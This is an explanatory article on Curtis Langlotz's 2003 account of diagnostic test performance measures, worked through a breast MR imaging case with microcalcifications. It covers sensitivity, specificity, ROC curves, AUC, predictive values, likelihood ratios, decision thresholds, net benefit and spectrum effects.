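# Curtis Langlotz on measuring the performance of diagnostic tests, from imaging examinations to AI models

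## What do sensitivity, specificity and ROC curves tell a radiologist?

A diagnostic test gives evidence about whether a patient has a particular disease, but any such test can miss disease that is present or indicate disease that is absent. Clinicians and statisticians describe these errors with measures such as sensitivity, specificity, receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, predictive values and likelihood ratios. These measures serve different purposes, and one that helps a researcher compare two scanners may not help a patient decide about a biopsy.

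In his July 2003 article "Fundamental Measures of Diagnostic Examination Performance", Curtis Langlotz, an American radiologist and informatician, sorted these measures by their uses. The article appeared in *Radiology*, the journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), as part of its *Radiology Statistical Concepts Series*. Langlotz was then at the University of Pennsylvania, where he had trained in radiology after earning a medical degree and a doctorate in medical information science at Stanford. He spent 20 years on the Pennsylvania faculty and returned to Stanford in 2014, according to RSNA (2023), which named him president of its board in November 2023. *Curtis Langlotz*, a profile by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists him as director of the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging.

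The journal had a practical reason for teaching statistics to radiologists. In January 2001 it began sending manuscripts with statistical content to statisticians, and its editor, Anthony Proto, reported that one of their most common complaints was that authors had picked the wrong statistical test for their data. Kimberly Applegate and Philip Crewson, who coordinated the series, wrote in its opening article that research methods had long been a low priority in radiologists' training. They added that many people believed up to half of all medical articles had statistical flaws. They wanted readers to be able to judge a study, not to become statisticians.

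Langlotz had a narrower complaint. Most of the radiology literature concerns the accuracy of examinations, he observed, yet new imaging technologies remain hard to assess, partly because researchers do not always measure accuracy with a clinical use in mind. On this point he cited Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, who arranged the possible merits of an imaging test on six levels:

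1. technical quality of the images
2. diagnostic accuracy, including sensitivity and specificity
3. effect on the referring physician's diagnostic thinking
4. effect on the plan of treatment
5. effect on the patient's health
6. costs and benefits to society

Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. Accuracy is the second level, three below benefit to the patient. Sunshine and Applegate (2004) point out in *Technology Assessment for Radiologists* that a highly accurate scan changes nothing if the patient's history has already settled the diagnosis. They also explain that researchers often stop at accuracy because health outcomes are hard to measure. A trial of CT screening for lung cancer that measured them needed some 50,000 patients, eight years and $200 million.

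### The woman with microcalcifications

Langlotz builds his article around one case. A radiologist reads a mammogram and finds a cluster of suspicious microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that do not indicate definite cancer but require a more definitive work-up. The referring physician phones to say the patient wants to know whether magnetic resonance (MR) imaging of the breast might help her.

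To quantify a test's performance, Langlotz makes three simplifying assumptions: there is a reference standard, an examination whose result is taken as the truth about whether disease is present; the test result is either positive or negative; and the question concerns a single disease. He concedes that none of these is quite realistic. Even tissue analysis is fallible, which may be why the older term "gold standard" was falling out of favor. Many tests also yield a continuous value, such as the degree of narrowing in a blood vessel, and someone has to choose the threshold that separates positive from negative.

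His data are interim results from an experiment in women with suspicious breast lesions who were about to undergo surgical biopsy. Each woman had a contrast-enhanced MR examination first, and analysis of the tissue that the surgeon removed then supplied the reference standard. The counts for the 182 women fill a two-by-two table:

| MR imaging result | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
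| Positive | 71 (true positives) | 28 (false positives) | 99 |
| Negative | 3 (false negatives) | 80 (true negatives) | 83 |
| Total | 74 | 108 | 182 |

The first of Langlotz's nine principles defines sensitivity, the proportion of people with the disease who test positive. It uses only the "Malignant" column, where 71 of 74 women tested positive, giving a sensitivity of 96%. Machine-learning researchers call this recall. The second principle defines specificity, the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. It uses only the "Benign" column, where 80 of 108 women tested negative, giving a specificity of 74%. All 108 had a lesion suspicious enough for surgery, so "healthy" here means only that the lesion was not cancer.

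The article gives no confidence intervals, and the sensitivity estimate depends on just three missed cancers. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of roughly 89% to 99% for sensitivity and 65% to 81% for specificity. The width of the sensitivity range would matter to a woman thinking of skipping her biopsy, because the test would miss about one cancer in 100 at the upper end and about one in nine at the lower end.

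Sensitivity and specificity are worth keeping as two numbers because a single figure for overall accuracy depends on how common the disease is in the group. The MR examination gave the right answer for 151 of the 182 women, an overall accuracy of 83%. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, gives the extreme case of a disease that affects 1% of a screened population, where a system can be "99% accurate" by calling everybody negative. With the sensitivity and specificity in Langlotz's table, MR imaging would be only about 74% accurate in that population, because nearly everyone is healthy and the test is right for about 74% of healthy people. Its accuracy would be lower than that of a a procedure that finds no cancer, even though MR imaging finds 96% of cancers.

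Overall accuracy can also mislead because it changes with how common the disease is, even when the test stays the same. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Their Use in Radiology* (Obuchowski, 2003) illustrates this with a fictitious mammography study in which sensitivity is 96% and specificity is 36%. Overall accuracy is 66% when half the patients have cancer but 39% when one in 20 does. It also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which few patients would accept.

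### Which error matters more

Under Principle 3, a sensitive test is more valuable when false negatives are the worse error, and a specific test is more valuable when false positives are. Langlotz applies this rule to the woman with microcalcifications by asking which mistake her doctors would regret more. A false negative could let a cancer progress until the next follow-up. A false positive would lead to a biopsy of a benign lesion, but she would have had that biopsy anyway without MR imaging. Sensitivity matters more in her case because MR imaging can help only by sparing some women surgery, and that is safe only if a negative result is trustworthy.

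The verdict depends on the situation and can be different for another use of breast imaging. When doctors screen women without symptoms, about one in 200 has cancer, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false positives than true positives. Sunshine and Applegate therefore ask for high specificity in a screening test and accept modest sensitivity. They put screening mammography at about 75% sensitivity and 90% to 95% specificity, nearly the reverse of the MR figures.

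Principle 3 is a rule of thumb, and Langlotz leaves the quantitative version to other authors. Applying it also requires being able to increase either sensitivity or specificity. According to principle 4, increasing one lowers the other, because the two measures depend on each other. Langlotz gives the example of two radiologists looking for congestive heart failure on the same chest radiographs. One applies strict criteria and calls few films positive, so this reader misses more disease but raises fewer false alarms than the other, who applies flexible criteria. Their sensitivities and specificities differ even though they read the same films and may be equally skilled.

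Sensitivity and specificity often cannot settle which of two tests is better, because commonly one test has the higher sensitivity and the other the higher specificity. Metz traces the problem to confusing how well a test can separate sick from healthy people with how its reader chooses to balance false positives against false negatives. These vary independently, but a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values reflects both. The more sensitive test might be better, worse, or equally good but read by someone who calls results positive more readily.

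### Building an ROC curve

Principle 5 is that ROC curves can compare accuracy regardless of how strict the reader is. Lee Lusted, a pioneer in the study of diagnostic imaging, described this use in 1971. To draw an ROC curve, Langlotz drops the assumption that a result must be positive or negative. The reader rates each case on a six-point scale from "definitely cancer" to "definitely benign", and the analyst then tries every possible cutoff on that scale.

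An invented example shows the procedure. Suppose that a radiologist rates images from 100 patients with cancer and 100 without, with these results:

| Rating | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer | Sensitivity if this rating or a more suspicious one counts as positive | Specificity at the same cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely cancer | 40 | 2 | 40% | 98% |
| Probably cancer | 25 | 6 | 65% | 92% |
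| Possibly cancer | 15 | 12 | 80% | 80% |
| Possibly benign | 10 | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Probably benign | 6 | 25 | 96% | 35% |
| Definitely benign | 4 | 35 | 100% | 0% |

With the strictest cutoff, only "definitely cancer" counts as positive. That catches 40 of the 100 cancers and wrongly flags two healthy patients, so sensitivity is 40% and specificity is 98%. Moving the cutoff down one step also counts "probably cancer" as positive. This catches 65 cancers in total and wrongly flags eight healthy patients, so sensitivity rises to 65% and specificity falls to 92%. Each further step groups the ratings into a new two-by-two table with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The last row in the table of cutoffs counts every patient as positive, which requires no skill.

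Each cutoff becomes a point on a graph, with the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. The five points here are (2, 40), (8, 65), (20, 80), (40, 90) and (65, 96). The curve starts at (0, 0), where nobody tests positive, and ends at (100, 100), where everybody does. A perfect test's curve would run straight up the left side and along the top, while guessing would give the diagonal between those two corners.

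The example shows the difficulty with principle 4. One person's ratings of one set of images gave both 65% sensitivity with 92% specificity and 90% sensitivity with 60% specificity. If two hospitals each reported one of these pairs, a reader might suppose that they used different equipment or had radiologists of different ability.

A curve does not say where on it to operate. For that, Obuchowski gives a rule: choose the cutoff that maximizes

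sensitivity − *m* × (1 − specificity),

where *m* is the odds against disease before the test, multiplied by the harm of a false positive relative to the harm of a false negative. (Each harm is the extra cost of the error over the correct result for the same patient.) In the invented sample half the patients have cancer, so the odds are even. If the two errors are equally harmful, *m* is 1 and the best cutoff is "possibly cancer", with 80% for both measures. If missing a cancer is three times as harmful as a false alarm, *m* falls to one third, and it pays to count "possibly benign" cases as positive as well. Keep that ratio of harms but let only one patient in 10 have cancer, and *m* rises to 3. The best cutoff then moves up to "probably cancer". Principle 3 is the qualitative half of this formula. The other half, the frequency of disease, is missing from Langlotz's rule of thumb, and it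 can outweigh the harms.

### The area under the curve

Researchers who want a single number usually use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The simplest way to calculate it is to join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the strips beneath them. In the example, the strip between false-positive rates of 8% and 20% is 0.12 wide and on average 0.725 high, so its area is 0.087. The six strips add up to 0.868, or about 0.87, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to a perfect test.

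Langlotz writes that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) has "no intrinsic clinical meaning" and that no AUC value marks the point at which a test becomes useful. He asks whether a patient with an abnormal mammogram should be satisfied to hear that the AUC of breast MR imaging is 0.83.

The first half of the charge is too strong if taken literally, as an article in his own reference list shows. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that the AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased person as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. This holds for any distribution of ratings. In the invented example, the 100 cancer patients and 100 healthy patients form 10,000 pairs. The cancer patient has the more suspicious rating in 8,230 pairs, the healthy patient does in 870,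 and the two tie in 900. Counting each tie as half gives 8,680 out of 10,000, the same 0.868 found with the strips.

Ties also explain why a coarse rating scale can lower the estimated area under the ROC curve. From one reader's five-category ratings of 109 CT images of the head, Hanley and McNeil calculated an area of 0.893 by counting pairs and 0.911 by fitting a smooth curve. Counting pairs gives the area under straight lines between the points on the graph, and those lines run below what is presumably a rounded curve.

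So a radiologist could tell Langlotz's patient, truthfully and in terms she would understand, that in 83 of 100 such pairs the woman with cancer would have the more suspicious scan. But this may not be clinically meaningful. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, object that patients do not come to the clinic in pairs. A doctor never has to pick out the sick one of two people when exactly one is sick. The woman with microcalcifications wants to know about herself, so she needs a predictive value, the probability of disease given her own result.

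She also can't read an AUC of 0.83 as "right 83% of the time". Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, show that the AUC is higher than the share of correct diagnoses, even at the most accurate cutoff and with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. In the invented example, the AUC is 0.87 and that share is 80%.

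The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not show whether a test's most positive and most negative readings are equally reliable. In a multiple sclerosis study that Obuchowski recounts, MR imaging of the head had an AUC of 0.82 among 303 patients with suspected disease, almost exactly Langlotz's figure. Readers called the disease definitely present in only two of the 140 patients who did not have it, so a reading of "definitely present" all but established the diagnosis. But they also called it definitely absent in 35 of the 163 patients who did have it, so a doctor could not rely on the most negative reading.

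The second half of the criticism, that no AUC is enough to show a test is useful, has held up well. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) defend the AUC against critics who call it misleading when disease is rare. They say it has a clear interpretation and recommend that researchers always report it. But they agree with Langlotz that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful, because the AUC doesn't account for the consequences of each kind of error.

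Langlotz limits the AUC to comparing two examinations, but even that may be too generous, because their ROC curves can cross. Obuchowski draws two curves that each have an area of 0.80, but one has clearly higher sensitivity at false-positive rates below 20%, the range that matters in her example. Metz warns that the test with the smaller total area can even be the better one in the range that doctors would use. One remedy is to measure the area over that range only, but somebody has to choose the range. Van Calster and colleagues reject this remedy because, they argue, a minimum acceptable sensitivity or specificity has no basis in decision theory.

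The comparison can also fail because of the ratings themselves. Mallett and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which 10 radiologists looked for polyps, the precursors of colon cancer, on CT scans of 107 patients, with and without detection software. With the software, one radiologist gained 22 percentage points in sensitivity and lost 11 in specificity, a trade that patients and doctors generally favor, but this reader's AUC fell. Another gained four points in specificity and none in sensitivity, but had one of the largest rises in AUC. The radiologists had given confidence scores only where they believed they saw a polyp, so the analysts had to enter zero for all other patients. False alarms were also very rare, with a median of two patients per reader without the software, so most of each curve had to be extrapolated. One reader's scores produced an AUC of 0.74 when the analysts counted pairs,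 and 0.92 or 0.95 when they used two curve-fitting programs.

Mallett and colleagues selected these five readers because they showed the problems best, so the figures do not measure how often these problems affect an AUC. The problems also depend on the task. A radiologist who searches a colon and finds nothing has nothing to rate. In Langlotz's case, every woman has a visible lesion and the reader only has to judge how suspicious it looks, which a six-point scale can record.

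## What does a positive or negative result mean for the patient?

Langlotz's sixth principle is that a diagnostic examination changes our belief about how likely a disease is. The woman with microcalcifications has some probability of cancer before her scan, and the result raises or lowers it. In his breast MR imaging table, 74 of the 182 women had cancer, so a woman about to have a surgical biopsy has a 41% chance of cancer before the scan, if we know nothing about how her lesion looks on the mammogram.

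Principle 7 defines the positive predictive value (PPV) as the probability of disease given a positive result. The PPV uses only the "Positive" row of the table, where 71 of 99 women had cancer, so it is 72%. Principle 8 defines the negative predictive value (NPV) as the probability of no disease given a negative result. In the "Negative" row, 80 of 83 women had benign lesions, so the NPV is 96%. The other three had cancer, so a woman with a negative scan still has about a 4% chance of having it.

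A patient cannot learn her chance of having cancer from the test's sensitivity. The 96% figure applies only to patients in the table's "Malignant" column, and she doesn't yet know whether she is one of them. After the scan she knows only her row, which is her test result. Langlotz imagines her asking, "Do I have cancer?", and the predictive values give the best answer available before a biopsy. A doctor who confused sensitivity with positive predictive value would tell a woman with a positive scan that she had a 96% chance of cancer, when the table puts it at 72%. The NPV is also 96%, which Langlotz notes is a coincidence.

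### Likelihood ratios

Predictive values have one serious weakness, which is that they depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. A woman whose chance of cancer before the scan is not 41% cannot simply borrow the 72% and the 4%. Principle 9 offers a way round this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of a given result in a person with the disease divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. There is one ratio for each result:

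- positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.96 / 0.26 = 3.7
- negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.055, from the unrounded counts

A positive scan is 3.7 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it. A negative scan is about 18 times as likely in a woman without cancer as in a woman with it.

The likelihood ratio multiplies odds, so the doctor first has to convert the probability to odds. Odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent, which in this case is 74/108, or 0.69. Multiplying by 3.7 gives odds of about 2.5 after a positive scan. Dividing 2.5 by one plus 2.5 converts the odds back to a probability, about 72%. For a negative scan, multiplying 0.69 by 0.055 gives odds of 0.038, or a probability of just under 4%. Both results match the rows of the table. The method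 becomes useful when a patient has a different starting probability. A woman who starts at 10% has odds of 0.11, and a positive scan raises her probability to 29%.

Langlotz judged the likelihood ratio "probably underused in the radiology literature", despite his reservations about it. Most people find odds less intuitive than probabilities, and the ratios make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where 4.0 and 0.25 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. (They change a starting probability of 50% to 80% and 20%, respectively.) The same ratio also changes the probability by different amounts in different patients. A ratio of 3.7 adds 31 percentage points for a woman whose starting probability is 41%, but only seven for one whose starting probability is 90%.

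Langlotz's worry about odds is reasonable, since even a specialist can make mistakes with them. In *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, Habibzadeh (2025) considers a 25-year-old man with a positive blood test for prostate cancer. Assuming a 0.5% chance of the disease before the test, Habibzadeh calculates a chance below 5% after it. When repeating the calculation with odds, Habibzadeh mistakenly starts from 5% instead of 0.5% and gets 34%.

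### Is 4% low enough to wait?

After a negative scan, the woman still has a 4% chance of cancer. Langlotz leaves open whether that is low enough for her to put off surgery and return for a follow-up examination. He writes that doctors and patients usually weigh this trade-off implicitly, though decision analysis can make it explicit. For the quantitative side of principle 3, he refers readers to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980).

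Their approach starts from a formula that the same two physicians published in 1975 and that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the patient has the disease, and *H* the harm of acting when the patient does not. At a probability of disease *p*, acting brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The two are equal when

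*p* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

This is the decision threshold. Above it the doctor should act, and below it the doctor should hold off.

For the woman with a negative scan, acting means an immediate biopsy. *B* is the benefit to her of finding a cancer now instead of at follow-up, and *H* is the burden of surgery on a benign lesion. If all 83 women with negative scans wait, 80 avoid a needless biopsy and three have their cancer diagnosed late. Waiting is better if 3*B* is less than 80*H*, which means a late diagnosis must be less than about 27 times as bad as a needless biopsy. If 3*B* equals 80*H*, the threshold is 3.6%, the same as the chance of cancer after a negative scan.

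The figure of 27 is based on three women. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 10% for the chance of cancer after a negative scan. The break-even ratio is about 80 needless biopsies at the low end of that interval and nine at the high end.

Breast radiologists already have a convention for a similar choice. They call a finding "probably benign", and follow it up instead of taking a biopsy, when its chance of being cancer is no more than about 2%. That threshold treats one delayed cancer diagnosis as equal in harm to 49 needless biopsies, and by that standard the 4% risk in Langlotz's table is too high. In 2006, a US government review estimated that 38 of every 1,000 women with a negative MR examination would have cancer, according to the oncology news site CancerNetwork. That is close to the rate in Langlotz's table. The review concluded that MR imaging could not replace biopsy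 for women at average risk if the acceptable risk is below 2%.

### Which women should have the scan?

Pauker and Kassirer also ask whether to do the test, and they derive two thresholds for the probability of disease before testing. If the probability is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The result can usefully change the treatment decision only when the probability lies between the two.

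The likelihood ratios give both limits for breast MR imaging, if we ignore the scan's risks and cost. Suppose a woman wants a biopsy whenever her chance of cancer exceeds 2%. A negative scan brings her chance below 2% only if it started below about 27%, and a positive scan raises it above 2% only if it started above about 0.5%. A woman who starts at 41% is outside this range and should go straight to biopsy. Other estimates of the upper limit are lower. Fueger, Tollens and colleagues (2025) put it at 22% in *Cost-effectiveness of contrast-enhanced breast MRI in suspicious mammographic microcalcifications*. According to the update of the government review, *Noninvasive diagnostic tests for breast abnormalities*, extra imaging is potentially useful only below 12%.

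But 41% is an average over women with very different lesions, and her radiologist can judge from her mammogram how suspicious hers is. *MRI for the assessment of malignancy in BI-RADS 4 mammographic microcalcifications* (Bennani-Baiti, Dietzel and Baltzer, 2017) covers 248 MR examinations of suspicious microcalcifications that radiologists had sorted into three grades. The first column of figures below gives the share that proved malignant in each grade. The other two show the result of applying Langlotz's likelihood ratios to that share, assuming the ratios are the same for every grade.

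| Grade of suspicion | Chance of cancer before MR imaging | After a positive scan | After a negative scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4a (lowest) | 18% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 4b | 42% | 73% | 3.8% |
| 4c (highest) | 95% | 99% | 52% |

With a 2% threshold, a woman in the lowest grade could wait after a negative scan rather than have a biopsy. The scan is pointless for a woman in the highest grade, because she needs a biopsy whatever it shows.

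### Net benefit

Researchers who evaluate tests use the same reasoning in a measure called net benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of a method named decision curve analysis, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. For *N* patients and a decision threshold *p*,

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *p*/(1 − *p*),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The last factor is the threshold expressed as odds, and it converts false positives into the same currency as true positives. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The odds at 20% are one to four, so each false positive costs him a quarter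 of a true positive.

For the 182 women, we can compare a policy of biopsying everyone immediately with one of scanning everyone and biopsying only those with positive scans. Under the first policy, all 182 count as positive.

| Policy | Cancers found at once | Needless biopsies | Net benefit, threshold 2% | Net benefit, threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy for all | 74 | 108 | 0.394 | 0.341 |
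| MR imaging first | 71 | 28 | 0.387 | 0.373 |
| Biopsy for none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 2%, biopsy for all is better by 0.007 or 0.008, equivalent to finding seven or eight extra cancers promptly per 1,000 women. At 10%, MR imaging first is better by 0.032. The two strategies are equal when three cancers equal 80 false positives multiplied by the threshold odds, which is again at a threshold of 3.6%.

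MR imaging first is also better than biopsy for none up to a threshold of 72%. So it is the best of the three policies for thresholds between 3.6% and 72%, the probabilities of cancer after a negative and a positive scan. A scan can help a woman decide whether to have a biopsy only if her threshold lies between these two probabilities.

Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, propose net benefit to radiologists as an alternative to the AUC. They accept the AUC for early research on a test but prefer net benefit once the clinical use is known, because it takes account of prevalence and of the different harms of the two errors. Their version is

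change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/*W*) × (1 − prevalence)/prevalence,

where *W* is the number of extra false positives that one extra true positive is worth. Going from biopsy for all to MR imaging first lowers sensitivity by 0.041 and raises specificity from zero to 0.74. The result is zero when *W* is 27, so the two formulas agree.

*W* is hard to choose. In a study of polyp-detection software, Halligan and colleagues set it at 3 after consulting clinicians, but later concluded that the true figure was far higher. They cite research that found women would accept 500 false positives in mammography for one additional cancer found. If that figure applied here, no woman with a 4% chance of cancer should wait. But the woman with microcalcifications might reasonably accept far fewer false positives, because she faces surgery, whereas a false alarm at screening usually leads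 to more imaging.

### The cost of waiting

Hrung, Langlotz and colleagues (1999) had already studied this choice with a fuller model, a Markov model, which simulates patients moving between states of health over time. *Cost-effectiveness of MR imaging and core-needle biopsy in the preoperative work-up* compared three policies for a woman with a suspicious breast lesion: immediate surgical biopsy, MR imaging first, and core-needle biopsy (removing small tissue samples through a hollow needle) first. Its data on test accuracy, cancer stages and tumor progression rates came from the literature, and its costs came from the literature and Medicare fees.

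| Policy | Quality-adjusted life expectancy (years) | Lifetime treatment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate surgical biopsy | 17.409 | $31,438 |
| MR imaging first | 17.405 | $29,072 |
| Core-needle biopsy first | 17.398 | $28,573 |

Immediate surgery gave the longest life expectancy, but only by 0.004 years, or about a day and a half, compared with MR imaging. Surgery cost $2,366 more, or roughly $590,000 for each additional quality-adjusted year. Hrung and colleagues concluded that testing before surgery was cost-effective for most suspicious lesions across a wide range of assumptions about prevalence, tumor growth and prices. The choice between MR imaging and needle biopsy depended heavily on the accuracy of each and on the patient's preferences.

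In the model, surgery for everyone gives slightly better health outcomes than waiting after a negative scan, so the argument for waiting in 2003 was mainly about money. The loss from waiting also falls on only a few women. If three women in 182 have a cancer diagnosed late, as in Langlotz's table, an average loss of a day and a half per woman amounts to about three months for each of those three.

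The conclusion also depended on accurate MR imaging. In *Accuracy of MR imaging in the work-up of suspicious breast lesions*, a companion meta-analysis of 16 studies, Hrung, Sonnad and colleagues (1999), including Langlotz, found a specificity of 67% at a sensitivity of 95%, somewhat worse than the 74% specificity and 96% sensitivity in Langlotz's table. They wrote that MR imaging would be a cost-effective alternative to surgical biopsy only if it performed at least as well as in the best recent studies.

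Needle biopsy has since become the standard next step for such lesions, so a negative scan now spares a woman a needle biopsy, a much smaller procedure than an operation. Fueger and colleagues modeled the choice between MR imaging and immediate needle biopsy over three years and found almost no difference. Starting with MR imaging cost $56,918 per woman and yielded 2.932 quality-adjusted years, against $56,898 and 2.930 for immediate biopsy. The small gain in quality-adjusted years came from their assumption that an unnecessary biopsy reduces quality of life by 0.05, for which they had no empirical data. Without that assumption, the two policies gave identical health outcomes. Fueger and colleagues recommend offering MR imaging as an option for the patient and doctor to discuss, mainly for the lower grades of suspicion.

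### Do clinicians find predictive values easier?

Langlotz writes that predictive values have more "intuitive appeal" than sensitivity and specificity, and Habibzadeh still calls them much more comprehensible to clinicians. Research on health professionals only partly supports this. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, mostly of doctors or medical students, in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* (2015). When given a choice of definitions for sensitivity, 76% to 88% of doctors picked the right one. In one study, 76% could define sensitivity but only 61% could define positive predictive value. In another, just 17% could define the positive likelihood ratio.

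The review does support Langlotz's case on whether people can use these numbers, which is a different skill from recognizing a definition. In 13 studies, researchers gave participants the prevalence and the test's accuracy and asked for the probability of disease after the test. The share who answered correctly ranged from 0% to 61%, and most errors were overestimates. In one study, 56% thought that a negative result made disease more likely. If doctors so often fail to work out a predictive value from sensitivity, whoever reports a test's accuracy should calculate it for them.

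Likelihood ratios improved doctors' estimates in some studies and worsened them in others, although two studies found that presenting the ratios graphically helped. Whiting and colleagues suggest that the poor scores may reflect unfamiliarity more than inherent difficulty. In one survey, fewer than 1% of doctors said they knew and used likelihood ratios or ROC curves.

The format of the numbers made a more consistent difference. In five studies, health professionals gave better estimates when they saw natural frequencies (counts of people) instead of percentages. In one of the review's examples, 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer. Eight of those 10 have a positive mammogram, and so do 99 of the 990 without cancer. These counts make it easy to see that only eight of the 107 women with a positive result have the disease. In a randomized trial, 23% of estimates were correct with percentages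 alone and 48% with natural frequencies alone. Adding a diagram raised these figures to 68% and 73%.

Whiting and colleagues did not formally grade the quality of the studies, and their review covers professionals, not patients. Still, a two-by-two table already gives a study's results as counts, so a doctor could tell the woman with microcalcifications that 83 women in the study had a negative scan and three of them had cancer.

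## Do the measured values hold in a different group of patients?

Langlotz considers the main weakness of predictive values to be their dependence on how common the disease is. The women in his table were all about to have surgery for a suspicious lesion, and MR imaging found 96% of their cancers. He illustrates the weakness with the idea of offering the scan to every woman as a screening test because of this result.

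He simulates screening 20,050 low-risk women without symptoms, 50 of whom (0.25%) have a hidden cancer, and applies the 96% sensitivity and 74% specificity from his table:

| Simulated screening | Malignant | Benign | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 48 | 5,200 | 5,248 |
| Negative scan | 2 | 14,800 | 14,802 |
| Both results | 50 | 20,000 | 20,050 |

A positive scan raises a woman's chance of cancer from 0.25% to 0.9%, which Langlotz rounds to 1%. The same result meant a 72% chance for a woman awaiting surgery. The likelihood ratio is 3.7 in both cases, but for the first woman it multiplies odds of only 1 to 400. Langlotz thinks doctors would probably not perform 100 biopsies to find one cancer.

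Langlotz gives the negative predictive value as 0.01%, or two of 14,802 women, but that is the chance of cancer after a negative scan. The negative predictive value is 99.99%. The error doesn't affect his argument, because he goes on to treat the 0.01% correctly, as a fall in the chance of cancer from 0.25% that offers some reassurance but has no real clinical importance.

Langlotz proposes that doctors recalculate predictive values for their own patients by combining the sensitivity and specificity from a published study with the prevalence among those patients. This requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both groups. Langlotz writes that they "do not vary greatly among patient populations". His simulation relies on this, because it applies a specificity measured in 108 women with suspicious lesions to 20,000 women with no known lesion.

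### Why sensitivity and specificity can change

The case for Langlotz's premise is arithmetical. Specificity uses only the "Benign" column, so doubling the number of healthy women doubles both the true negatives and the false positives and leaves specificity unchanged, provided the added women resemble those already in the column. If they are easier or harder to tell apart from women with cancer, specificity changes, which is called a spectrum effect.

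Langlotz knew of the problem and referred readers to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who argued that a test can look better than it is if researchers study too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Their two examples were a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance that some cancers release, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Both tests had seemed promising at first but later disappointed doctors. Fifteen years before Langlotz's article, *Radiology* had published *Assessment of radiologic tests* (Begg and McNeil, 1988), which listed variation among patients, hospitals and radiologists as a source of bias.

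Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how the effect arises. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors define them with a cutoff. Diabetes, for instance, can be defined as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more. Because every measurement has some error, a test will often misclassify a person whose true value is 7.2 but hardly ever one whose true value is 12. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on what share of the people with and without the disease, respectively, are close to the cutoff.

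They simulated this by shifting a whole population's values downward. Disease became rarer, and most people who still had it were mild cases near the line, so sensitivity fell. Most healthy people were now far below the line, so specificity rose. Across the simulated range, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. Populations with the same prevalence could also give different results. When 20% of people had the disease, the test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity in one population, but 98% and 99% in another where the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

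In a hypothetical example of theirs, a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. In one report, researchers compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another report, from the general population, gives 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. At the correct prevalence of 10%, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures, but only 50% using the second's. Recruiting sick and healthy people separately tends to inflate sensitivity and specificity because, according to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, it often selects people who are more clearly sick or healthy than those seen in practice.

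### How often it happens

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an earlier review of 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of one test. In about one in three, prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose.

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the pattern for both measures in a much larger analysis, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, which covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They ranked the studies by prevalence within each meta-analysis and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. In the top quarter, the odds that a test would detect disease in a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it would correctly rule out disease in a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. So if a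 test had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the low-prevalence studies, we would expect about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the high-prevalence ones.

Those shifts are moderate, and Langlotz's "do not vary greatly" is a defensible description of the average test. It is less reliable for any particular test, since Murad and colleagues note that some reported changes have reached 40 percentage points. The association also doesn't show that prevalence itself affects a test's performance. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is mostly a proxy for severity, because specialist clinics see more patients with the disease and also sicker ones. Errors in the reference standard could also contribute.

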